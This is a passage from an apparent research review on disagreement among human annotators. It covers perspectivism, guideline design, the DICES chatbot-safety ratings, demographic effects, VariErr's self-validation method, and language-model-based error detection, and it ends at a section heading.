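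Only six responses (0.4% of the total), on three items, showed that the rater had misread the sentences. By comparison, screened ChaosNLI raters got 8% of clear items wrong. Writing an explanation probably makes people read more carefully, but it can also hide mistakes, since a person who chose a label by accident may still think of a good reason afterwards. LiveNLI is strong evidence that most of the competing labels on these items have defensible reasons, and weaker evidence that raters chose the labels for those reasons.

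### Human label variation and perspectivism

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in annotation, where raters did their best and more than one label is reasonable. It can arise because the item is ambiguous, the rater is uncertain, people truly disagree, or several answers are correct. Errors, such as slips of attention, are a separate category. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views can't all hold. In her view, a single gold label makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?"

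The definition depends on the word "plausible", and Plank doesn't offer a test for it. She cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski as finding plausible variation in at least 20% of their data. But two clusters of ratings don't show that both answers were reasonable. Plank lists distinguishing errors from valid labels as an important open problem.

Perspectivism is the view that datasets and models should preserve labels that reflect different standpoints instead of merging them into one. It goes further than Plank's definition, because someone could accept that both labels are valid and still want to merge them for convenience. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) credit Cabitza and colleagues with formalising the view for language technology in 2023. A common argument for it is that majority voting erases the views of minorities, because they are outvoted on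 nearly every item where their experience leads them to a different answer.

Xu and Jurgens separate systematic variation, which has a pattern a model could learn, from random variation. This distinction doesn't match the one between valid labels and errors. Raters who judge sentiment from keywords make systematic errors, and someone torn between two good readings may choose between them at random.

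### Instructions that ask for an opinion and instructions that impose a rule

Whether raters' different standpoints should appear in the labels depends on what the project asked for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of instructions. Under descriptive instructions, raters apply their own judgement, as in an opinion survey. Under prescriptive instructions, they all apply one standard, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs the descriptive kind, while an engineer enforcing a platform's content policy needs the prescriptive kind. Röttger and colleagues argue that most projects choose neither. The resulting labels mix personal opinions with half-applied rules and serve neither purpose well.

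They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 raters to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

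Raters were randomly assigned to groups, so differences in their ability can't plausibly explain a gap this large. People from the same pool reached a kappa of 0.78 when they had detailed rules, so a manager who saw only the 0.20 could easily blame the raters by mistake. The middle row shows that telling people to apply criteria has little effect if the criteria are brief. The raters with brief criteria also tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their personal feelings, which suggests that they filled gaps in the criteria with their own opinions.

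The experiment provides a measured comparison of short and long guidelines, which Aroyo and Welty's list of myths lacked. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement. The experiment didn't test whether they improved the labels, which would require a standard of hatefulness independent of the guidelines.

The wording also changes what counts as a mistake. Two raters asked what they personally feel about a post can answer differently without contradicting each other, and each can be wrong only by misreading the post or misreporting the feeling. If they disagree when following detailed rules, one of them has probably misapplied the rules, unless the rules have a gap. Röttger and colleagues conclude that agreement is a useful though noisy measure of quality for prescriptive labels, but can't measure how well raters performed on descriptive ones.

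### Safety ratings from a hundred people

To study standpoints in descriptive data, researchers need many more raters per item than the usual three to five. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected such data for chatbot safety. People had deliberately tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, in conversations of up to five turns, and raters judged its last reply. DICES has two parts:

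| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters recruited | 123 | 173 |
| Raters removed for poor work | 19 | 13 |
| Location of raters | US | US and India |
| Ratings per conversation | 104 after removals | 60–70 |
| Safety questions per conversation | 16 | 24 |

In the smaller part, every rater judged every conversation, and the researchers aimed for equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. Just over 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Trust and safety experts also labelled each conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34%. In nearly all of these, the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". These experts write the company's rating guidelines,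 so they were probably applying a policy while the crowd gave its own view. The mismatch alone doesn't show that either group judged badly.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, illustrate the role of standpoint with one of these conversations. A person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Of 104 raters, 61 rated this unsafe, 35 rated it safe, and 8 were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% chose unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. That is plausible, and if it is right, neither group misread the conversation. But Homan and colleagues picked this example from 350 conversations, and with groups this small, a few would show such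 a gap by chance.

Their main analysis is more systematic. It covers 252 raters and all 1,340 conversations, and uses a statistical model that gives each rater and each conversation its own baseline. They found strong combined effects of race and gender, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. They also found that Indigenous raters were especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, but there were only ten of them, so that result might not hold in another sample.

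Some of the disagreement in DICES comes from sources other than standpoint. The overall rating is "unsafe" if a rater answers yes to any question. Suppose a careful rater believes a conversation is safe but has a 2% chance of clicking yes by mistake on each of 16 questions. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. The rule also gives the same "unsafe" label to a rater who objects to misinformation and one who objects to bias. An unusually high rate of disagreement with others was one of the warning signs that led the team to inspect a rater's work. The team made the final decision by hand, but sincere raters with unusual views were more likely to come under suspicion. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from noise in this dataset needs more work.

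### How much do demographic groups explain?

If standpoints belonged mainly to demographic groups, knowing someone's age, gender or race would help predict their labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 raters. Their baseline was a neural network with a shared part that processes the comment and a small separate part for each rater. They then added a part for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, shared by all raters in that group. As a control, they also assigned raters at random to groups of the same sizes.

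Adding raters' real demographic groups to the model didn't improve its predictions. For women, the prediction score (F1, averaged over the two labels) was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random groups. No difference for gender, age, education or sexual orientation was statistically significant. The paper's title refers to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. Even if White raters are on average more likely to call African American English toxic, a particular White rater may not be.

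Demographics had little room to improve predictions in this test, because the network had already learned from each rater's other labels, which reflect whatever age or gender contributes to that rater's judgements. The result shows that group membership adds little once you have those labels, but it could still help predict the judgements of a rater whose labels you haven't seen.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model predicts labels from raters seen in training and from new raters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on five tasks, including the DICES-350 safety ratings, with about 147,000 labels from 2,614 raters. For raters seen in training, giving the model their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat, and giving it an ID number for each rater improved them much more. For new raters, demographics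 gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Most of the gain from demographics among raters seen in training came from people with a unique combination of attributes, which the model could use in place of an ID number.

A model can fail to learn a pattern that exists, especially with only 104 raters in the safety task. But regression studies, which estimate group effects directly, give a similar picture. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, examined four datasets of harmful language. In the two that they analysed in full, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect on its own. Most of the clear effects came from the wording of the item, such as the number of hateful words. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found effects of rater characteristics, and Maurer and colleagues think that the difference may arise because their model gives each rater a personal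 baseline. Without one, 50 labels from a single strict rater count as 50 separate pieces of evidence about that rater's group. (Their method also shrinks small effects towards zero, so it could miss weak ones.)

They did find that some characteristics matter for some content. In one dataset, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. Averaging over all items can hide differences like this, which may explain why overall effects are weak despite striking examples such as the lynching conversation.

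A large group difference can also explain little of the total variation. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that the odds of labeling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black raters as for White raters, yet differences between tweets account for 92% of the variance. With that odds ratio, if half of White raters call a tweet sexist, 85% of Black raters would too. If only 1% of White raters do, the figure for Black raters would be about 5%. If most tweets are clear, the group difference therefore rarely changes the label.

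These studies suggest that standpoints vary more between individuals than between demographic groups. The success of the ID numbers shows that individual raters have stable habits, so their differences aren't purely random. But those habits don't necessarily reflect defensible standpoints. A model given ID numbers would also learn to predict a rater who always clicks "safe" or one who misunderstood the instructions.

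### Five sources and their remedies

Harvey and colleagues use these distinctions to sort annotation problems by five sources, each of which requires a change to a different part of the process.

| Source | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater doesn't follow the instructions | Retrain raters, give feedback or remove raters |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't determine the label | Improve the instructions or change the set of labels |
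| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain enough information | Process the data differently or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on the rater's values, beliefs or assumptions | Improve the instructions or change the set of labels |
| Identity | The rater isn't from the population the project wants | Remove those raters |

Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" only for unclear instructions, a narrower sense than most researchers give it. They class unclear items under "impossibility." Their "identity" category covers labels that may be fine in content but came from the wrong kind of rater. They give the example of an AI system labeling data for a task meant to record human preferences.

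The wrong response to disagreement can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers often treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of workers. Disagreement on that scale more likely came from the task, so new workers would have run into the same problem. Harvey and colleagues recommend finding the source of disagreement before acting, for example by letting raters mark an item as impossible to label, which helps to separate missing information from unclear instructions.

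The categories overlap more than the table suggests. A rule about shared events would settle the boat example, which makes it a case of ambiguity. The rest of the news report would also settle it, which makes it a case of impossibility too. The diagnosis depends partly on what the project can change. The remedy for subjectivity also assumes that the project wants one standard. A descriptive project measures how labels depend on the raters' values, so instructions that removed that dependence would ruin the data.

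### Is any of the variation irreducible?

Researchers often say that valid variation can't be removed. Plank writes of "irreconcilable variation", and Xu and Jurgens write of "irreducible multiplicity". The evidence supports this view for some items but not for others.

Much ambiguity can be reduced. One sentence in the guidelines would settle whether the Mughal item is about one Prime Minister or possibly two, and everyone who understood the rule could follow it without changing their beliefs. Context can also help if it answers the question that divides the raters, although simply adding more text did not reduce disagreement in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's experiment. This variation is valid under the original task but disappears when the task is better specified.

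The rules worked differently in the hate speech experiment, where disagreement between pairs of raters fell from 26% with the personal question to 6% with detailed guidelines. Nothing suggests that the guidelines changed anyone's mind about which posts are hateful. The raters applied the guideline writers' standard for what counts as hateful, so their own differences of opinion presumably remained but no longer showed in the labels.

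Slips could account for all of the remaining 6% disagreement, so it may not be irreducible. If each rater mislabels a share e of the posts at random, two raters will differ on 2e(1 − e) of them. An error rate of just over 3% would produce 6% disagreement, and the screened ChaosNLI raters had a higher error rate than that on clear items. Röttger and colleagues are surely right that guidelines always have gaps and that raters fill them with personal judgement, but their experiment can't show how large that effect is.

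Judgements of likelihood are a better candidate for valid variation. If a project told raters to choose entailment whenever the hypothesis is at least 80% likely, they would no longer disagree about how much certainty entailment requires. But they would still have to estimate how likely it is that Sir James agrees, given that he nodded, and careful people can put that at 70% or at 90%. More rules could force agreement only by replacing the estimate, for example by declaring that a nod always means yes. Agreement is even harder to force on the personal question about hateful posts, because any instruction that made the answers converge would change the question.

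Variation can therefore be called irreducible only relative to a given item, set of instructions and purpose. It is irreducible if careful raters who understand all three still choose different labels. No dataset described so far directly measures how much variation is irreducible, because each contains an unknown number of slips.

### Keeping many labels and acting on one

Most arguments for keeping the different labels are practical, for instance that they help models learn. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (German for "end in itself"), argue that researchers first treated label variation as noise and later as a useful signal, and should now preserve it for its own sake because it embodies the plurality of human values. They argue that this matters more now that human judgements shape the behaviour of chatbots that millions of people consult. They recommend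 choosing raters as carefully as survey researchers choose respondents, and publishing each person's labels rather than an average.

They also state that label variation "cannot and should not be eliminated". "Cannot" is too strong for labels, since guidelines eliminated most of the variation in the hate speech experiment. "Should not" is a value judgement that no experiment can settle. It is persuasive when labels express values, as in the lynching conversation, but much weaker for ordinary ambiguity. A rule that both sentences refer to the same boat doesn't suppress anyone's views, and there is no reason to preserve a misreading. The argument therefore depends on separating sincere differences from mistakes, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is still difficult in practice.

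The main practical objection is that a system often has to choose a single action. A platform either removes a post or leaves it up, and a chatbot either answers a question or declines. Xu and colleagues accept this and suggest following the model of a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions. An AI system could likewise record the competing views and justify its decision in light of them.

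The comparison with a court works well for keeping a record of the votes, but it leaves open how to reach the decision. A court has rules that settle in advance which judges sit and how many votes are needed, and most annotation projects have no such rules. Xu and Jurgens found that fairness researchers in this field mostly measure how models treat different groups of raters, and seldom argue for how models should treat them. The choice of raters can change the decision. A company that followed the majority of all 104 raters would treat the chatbot's reply about the lynching tree as unsafe, while one that had recruited only the 25 White raters would not. If the company publishes the individual labels, other people can at least see that its decision depended on whom it asked.

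## How can error be told apart from valid variation?

Label counts can't separate misreadings from unusual but defensible readings, so researchers have mostly looked at the reasons raters give and whether raters stand by their labels later.

### Judging your own reasons a month later

VariErr, short for "variation versus error", uses both. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four raters with training in computational linguistics go through 500 MultiNLI items twice. The items came from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per item.

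In the first round, each rater chose one or more labels per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. The second round began at least a month later. For each item, the raters saw all the explanations together, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The raters never discussed the items with each other.

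Weber-Genzel and colleagues define three terms:

- An explanation is self-validated if the rater who wrote it answers "yes" to it in the second round.
- It is peer-validated if at least two of the other three raters answer "yes".
- A label is an error if none of the explanations for it is self-validated.

Under this rule, a minority label counts as valid variation as long as someone who gave it still accepts their own reason for it. This applies even to the label of a lone dissenter, whom Dawid and Skene's model and CrowdTruth would both rate as less reliable.

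In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. The table shows the second-round judgments, with each rater's judgment of their own explanation in bold.

| Label | Explanation (shortened) | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | no | no | no | **no** |
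| Neutral | The text says how low the price may be, not how high | **yes** | yes | yes | yes |
| Neutral | The text doesn't give the maximum cost | yes | yes | **yes** | yes |
| Contradiction | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | no | **no** | yes | yes |

Entailment and contradiction are errors because the raters who chose them later rejected them. But raters 3 and 4 accepted the explanation for contradiction, so that label would count as valid if peers decided. Here the original rater's revised judgment seems better than the peers' judgment, since "as low as" sets a minimum and doesn't rule out $5.

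Some errors are plain slips. On an item about Jesuits in Asia, rater 1 chose both contradiction and entailment, and justified entailment by writing that "the speaker does not understand". The item has no speaker, so the explanation was probably meant for a different item. All four raters, including rater 1, rejected the explanation.

| | First round | After self-validation | After peer-validation |
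|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels, summed over items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The raters' own verdicts removed 129 of the 878 labels (about 15%). Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 items (37.6%). Their rule can't produce that figure, because 129 erroneous labels can affect at most 129 items (26%). The 37.6% apparently counts every item on which a rater failed to validate one of their own explanations, even if another rater's validation kept the label. Neither percentage applies to NLI data in general, because ChaosNLI took only MultiNLI items on which the original raters had been closely split.

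Many items still had more than one label after self-validation, so ChaosNLI's distributions evidently contain both mistakes and valid variation. The rise in alpha is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing labels that other raters reject is bound to raise agreement. An alpha of 0.69 therefore doesn't show that the remaining labels are right. The 0.50 is more informative because the raters were judging their own work, but they could also see the other raters' reasons.

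### What self-validation misses

A rater may withdraw a label because the other raters' explanations exposed a mistake, or because they were persuasive. In one example, the premise is that students of human misery can "savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the hypothesis is that these students will be delighted to see how sad it is. Rater 4 chose contradiction in the mistaken belief that "savor" means to understand rather than to enjoy, and later withdrew the label. Rater 1 chose neutral because the text doesn't state that the students will be delighted, but later rejected this reason and accepted rater 2's argument that savouring implies delight. Both readings are defensible, so rater 1 may have yielded to persuasion rather than corrected a mistake. The neutral label was kept only because rater 3 had also chosen it and stood by it.

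A control group that judged only its own explanations would show how much the other raters' reasons matter. VariErr has no such group.

The rule is also more likely to flag labels that only one rater chose. Raters failed to validate 11.4% of their own explanations. If these failures were independent, the rule would count a label chosen by one rater as an error 11.4% of the time and a label chosen by two raters only 1.3% of the time. Labels chosen by one rater probably are wrong more often, but the rule would flag more of them even if they weren't. It can also flag a good label because of a clumsy explanation, since raters judged whether the reason made sense rather than whether the label was right.

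The opposite problem is a mistake that the rater never notices. In another item, Tommy brings a picture down "with terrific force on his head" as "he" steps across a threshold, and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his own head. Three of the four raters chose entailment and stood by it later, although the more natural story is that Tommy ambushed somebody coming through a door. Rater 3 had also chosen neutral, because the head might be another man's, and all three accepted that explanation too. But if it is unclear whose head Tommy hit, it doesn't follow that he hurt his own. The rule still counts entailment as valid, and it would probably also pass someone who wrongly thinks the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs ten cents.

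### Do raters agree with themselves?

A simpler check is to give raters the same items again and see whether they choose the same labels. Krippendorff calls this kind of reliability "stability", as distinct from agreement between raters and from accuracy, according to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020). Retests take time and money, and tired raters may do worse the second time.

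Few projects test whether raters give the same labels when they repeat a task. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 publications in computational linguistics and found 56 that reported raters' agreement with themselves. They then had sixteen crowd workers label 50 items for each of four tasks, and label the same items again two weeks later. They had picked items on which earlier raters disagreed.

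| Task | Two raters differ | One rater differs from their own earlier label | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 85% |
| Textual entailment (NLI) | 41.4% | 27.4% | 66% |
| Anaphora (does a phrase refer to something?) | 23.8% | 19.5% | 82% |

Overall, raters repeated their label 74.2% of the time. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), an earlier study of hate speech, found a rate of 74.5% over a similar period.

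The last column, which is not in the paper, helps to show whether individual raters are torn or differ from one another, a question ChaosNLI left open. If every rater picked a label for a given item with the same probabilities, two raters would disagree as often as one rater gives different labels on two occasions. Lasting differences between raters make them disagree more often than that. On the NLI items, inconsistency within raters can account for about two-thirds of the disagreement between them, and the other third points to lasting differences. On the other tasks, lasting differences account for less than a fifth.

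These shares are rough because the study was small and raters who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are. But the shares suggest that much of the disagreement on contested items would occur even if every rater had the same views. Carelessness doesn't explain all of it, and some raters were probably torn between labels. To contradict themselves on 27% of the NLI items through slips alone, raters would have to mislabel about 16% of items each time, twice the rate of the screened ChaosNLI raters on clear items.

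Abercrombie and colleagues propose reading the two kinds of agreement together:

| | Raters disagree with each other | Raters agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters repeat their own labels** | Different, stable views | Straightforward item |
| **Raters change their own labels** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic errors, or values that changed over time |

The matrix puts ambiguity and poor work in the same cell, so it doesn't make the hardest distinction. Stable disagreement can also come from a stable misconception. To test the matrix, the researchers had two specialists sort the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories had no significant relation to either kind of agreement (p = 0.26). The specialists also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.47 for the NLI items and 0.02 for anaphora. So the matrix may be wrong,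 or the specialists' labels may have been too unreliable to confirm it.

An annotator's consistency over time depends heavily on the task. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports that one specialist, marking the grammar of formulaic medieval Latin documents, made the same decision more than 99% of the time when a phrase came up again weeks or months later. The paper notes that a second specialist might still have decided differently. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and repeated the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. The sequence of labels was also much the same, but each label started a step earlier or later, which shows that inconsistency over time is not always random.

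Raters can also be consistent individually while disagreeing with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their scores never changed by more than one point, yet alpha between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. These figures overstate the contrast, because a one-point difference counts as stability in the first and as disagreement in the second.

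### A measurement model with one truth or many

Survey researchers and psychologists have long separated true answers from several kinds of error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply their methods to annotation. In the basic version of the model, a rater's tendency to give item j the correct label is

μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

- μⱼ stands for the item's true label.
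- βⱼ is the difficulty of the item, which affects everyone.
- ρᵢ is a lasting tendency of rater i, such as expertise or carelessness.
- σᵢⱼₜ is whatever happens on occasion t, such as fatigue or a slip.

An S-shaped curve turns the sum into a probability, as in GLAD. To allow for human label variation, Chew and colleagues replace the shared truth μⱼ with a separate truth for each rater, μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the rater's lasting interpretation of that item.

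Separating valid variation from slips depends on distinguishing δ from σ. This requires raters to label the same items more than once, because a lasting interpretation should recur and a slip usually shouldn't. Even with perfect data, though, the model would include a lasting misreading in that rater's truth, because the misreading also recurs.

Chew and colleagues fitted the model to VariErr, in which nobody labelled an item twice. They created two "trials" by coding each label in two ways. In the first, a label is an error if it differs from the consensus, which is the label whose explanations received the most approvals. In the second, such a label is *not* an error if the rater later rejected their own explanation for it. Rater 4's claim about the $5 newspaper preprint is an error in the first trial and correct in the second. Because both trials code the same labels, the variance between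 them, 0.05, can't measure how much raters vary from one occasion to another.

The other variances depend on what counts as an error:

| Definition of error | Variance between items | Variance between raters |
|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The rater later rejected their own explanation | 0.00 | 1.41 |

The second row measures how often raters reject their own explanations, not how often they disagree, though Chew and colleagues take it as evidence that disagreement mainly reflects lasting differences between raters. By their estimates, a typical rater rejects about 7% of their own explanations, compared with about 21% for a rater one standard deviation more self-critical and about 2% for a rater one standard deviation less self-critical. Some raters may have been careless in the first round or strict in the second, and neither would mean that they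 hold different views of what is true.

Item ambiguity, the strongest predictor in the paper, is also partly circular. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a label that differed from the consensus. But Chew and colleagues call an item ambiguous if at least one rater judged a second label valid, so the predictor comes from the same annotations as the outcome. If everyone gives an item only the consensus label, it can have neither a second label nor a departure from the consensus. Raters also had lower odds (0.68 times) of rejecting their own explanations on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues suggest that raters saw their own choices on these items as coherent, but this link is also partly circular, because rejecting explanations leaves fewer valid labels and makes an item less likely to count as ambiguous.

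### Comparing the variances

Chew and colleagues propose a diagnostic for deciding whether a task is better treated as having one truth or many. It models the probability that one rater, acting as judge, accepts another's explanation, and divides the variation among four sources.

| Source | What a high variance means | Variance in VariErr |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Some people accept explanations more readily than others | 1.16 |
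| Item | Some items attract explanations that people reject | 0.94 |
| Pair of labeler and judge | Some people accept particular colleagues' explanations unusually often or seldom | 0.23 |
| Labeler | Some people write explanations that others reject | 0.02 |

If there is one shared truth, the item variance should be much larger than the labeler, pair and judge variances. If truth differs from person to person, the labeler and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance. In VariErr, the item variance is nearly four times the labeler and pair variances combined, which counts against individual truths, but the judge variance is even larger than the item variance, which counts against a single shared truth.

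Chew and colleagues nevertheless conclude that individual truths describe VariErr better. Their argument relies on the variance between judges, but this mostly reflects how strict they are, and being strict about explanations isn't the same as reading the sentence differently. Under the model, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average accepts about 76% of explanations, while a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average accepts about 97%. On the item about Tommy, rater 4 rejected all five explanations, including their own.

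The pair variance is the better evidence for shared interpretations, but in four of the 16 pairs, raters judged their own explanations. If people favour their own, that alone would produce some pair variance. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that two raters may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, and they describe the diagnostic as evidence, rather than proof, of human label variation.

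The small number of raters makes all of this uncertain. As a rough guide, a 95% interval for a variance estimated from four people runs from about a third to 14 times the estimate. The model is more useful for planning a study that has many raters, the same items for everyone and real repeats than for what we have learned from it about VariErr so far.

Another approach, *NUTMEG* (2025), extends older models of rater accuracy so that different groups of raters can have different correct labels for the same item, while still discounting spammers. This protects a reading that a whole group shares, but it protects a lone dissenter less, and a mistake common to one group would look like a valid difference.

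### When agreement falls during a project

Ambiguity belongs to the items, so it should cause about as much disagreement at the end of a project as at the start, provided the items are similar. Disagreement caused by fatigue should increase. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Three native-speaking students labelled the tweets in a training round and seven batches. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

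Annotators most often confused negative with neutral throughout, in 1,448 cases, compared with 420 for positive and neutral. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this to the indirect and ironic style of political tweets, and regard it as real ambiguity. They describe this confusion as stable across batches and attribute the fall in kappa to a later increase in confusion between all the labels, which would be a sign that the annotators' work was getting worse.

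That would be a good way to tell the two apart, but their results don't clearly support it. The same paper reports that confusion between negative and neutral increased in the later batches, while confusion involving the two rarest labels stayed negligible. If much of the increase was on that one ambiguous boundary, either tired raters or harder tweets could explain it. Tweet length had little relation to agreement, but length is a poor measure of how hard irony is to recognise.

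Abdulmumin and colleagues also found that raters' runs of identical labels grew longer during the project, from an average of 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. They interpret this as labelling on autopilot. But runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. Given the dataset's overall shares of positive, negative and neutral tweets, labels in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets, so a moderate shift in the mix of tweets could explain the increase.

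Timing had the strongest relation to agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three raters labelled a tweet within the same minute, 0.80 when their labels were between a minute and a day apart, and 0.65 when they were further apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that raters who work at the same time have similar context and energy levels, and that spreading the work over weeks lowered agreement.

The raters may instead have been sitting together and comparing answers. They were supposed to work separately, but for 901 tweets, all three labels came within a minute of each other. Comparing answers would explain why agreement drops sharply once the gap between labels exceeds a minute, then stays level for gaps of up to a day. If so, the high kappa at short gaps was inflated, and the later figures are closer to how much three people agree when they work independently. The timestamps can't show which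 explanation is right.

### Can software find the errors?

Each rater spent about 41 hours on VariErr's 500 items, so an automatic method would save a lot of work. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested several methods by having each one rank the 878 first-round labels from most to least likely to be an error. A method that put every error at the top of the list would score an average precision of 100.

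| Ranking based on | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 14.7 | 15 |
| A small model's average confidence in the label during training | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4's scores for the raters' explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Number of votes among ChaosNLI's 100 raters | 32.5 | 35 |
| Number of votes among VariErr's four raters | 40.8 | 42 |
| Number of approvals from the other VariErr raters | 46.5 | 47 |

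GPT-4 found nearly as many errors in its top 100 labels as the best human method did, but its false alarms are the main concern. At most 11 of the 100 were the only valid label for their item, so at least 43 were valid labels on items with more than one valid label. Deleting all 100 would have removed about as much valid variation as error.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues suggest that a few trained raters detect errors better than 100 crowd workers. But the rule for deciding what counts as an error favours labels that several of the four trained raters chose, so detecting errors by counting those raters' votes had a built-in advantage.

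*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the human raters in both rounds with four open language models, which wrote explanations and then scored them. The best average precision was 26.8. The larger models gave reasons for all three labels on every item, while people gave reasons for an average of 1.76 labels per item. Being able to think of a reason for a label is therefore weak evidence that the label is valid.

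Zuo and colleagues also removed the flagged errors from VariErr's labels and trained two small models on the remaining labels. They then tested how well the models predicted ChaosNLI's labels on other items.

| Training labels | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round labels | 0.584 | 0.625 |
| Without the errors that raters identified | 0.550 | 0.613 |
| Without the errors that language models identified | 0.586–0.642 | 0.629–0.676 |

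The comparison behind this result favoured the language models. Zuo and colleagues chose the cut-off for rejecting an explanation partly by how closely the resulting labels matched ChaosNLI's distributions, and the test used labels from the same crowd. Those labels also contain the crowd's mistakes, so a model trained on cleaner data could score worse by answering correctly. On a second measure, the distance from ChaosNLI's full label distributions, removing the errors that language models identified usually gave slightly worse results than keeping every label.

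Detection works much better when most items have one correct answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) compared the answers of 114 AI models on seven benchmarks. Stronger models should match a correct answer key more often than weaker ones, so the method flags items on which they match it less often. In one such item, the response marked as better was a guide to Japanese business etiquette that told readers to expect women to take the lead in meetings. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key. Precision was lower among less suspicious items, largely because some had no single best answer. Land and Bikel checked the method against verdicts that a language model compiled from several strong models' judgments, so a misconception common to strong models would cause errors in both the method and the check.

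Simpler signals, such as a language model's confident disagreement with a human label, also flag a mixture of errors and valid labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), when a model was more than 95% confident in a different label, the human label was wrong in just over two-thirds of cases. The paper estimates that 6% to 21% of labels in the datasets it examined are wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of items in two datasets that translate sentences into formal logic, and correcting them raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points.

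The clearest breakdown comes from photographs. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) ran 103 classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Its main analysis covers the images that 66 of them, all trained on ImageNet's own labels, unanimously got wrong. According to later human relabelling, 61% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects that could have been labelled. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 recognised. These results depend on who checks the labels. Two separate projects have had people relabel these photographs, and they agree on whether the original label was right for only 86% of them.

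## Do expertise and discussion remove disagreement?

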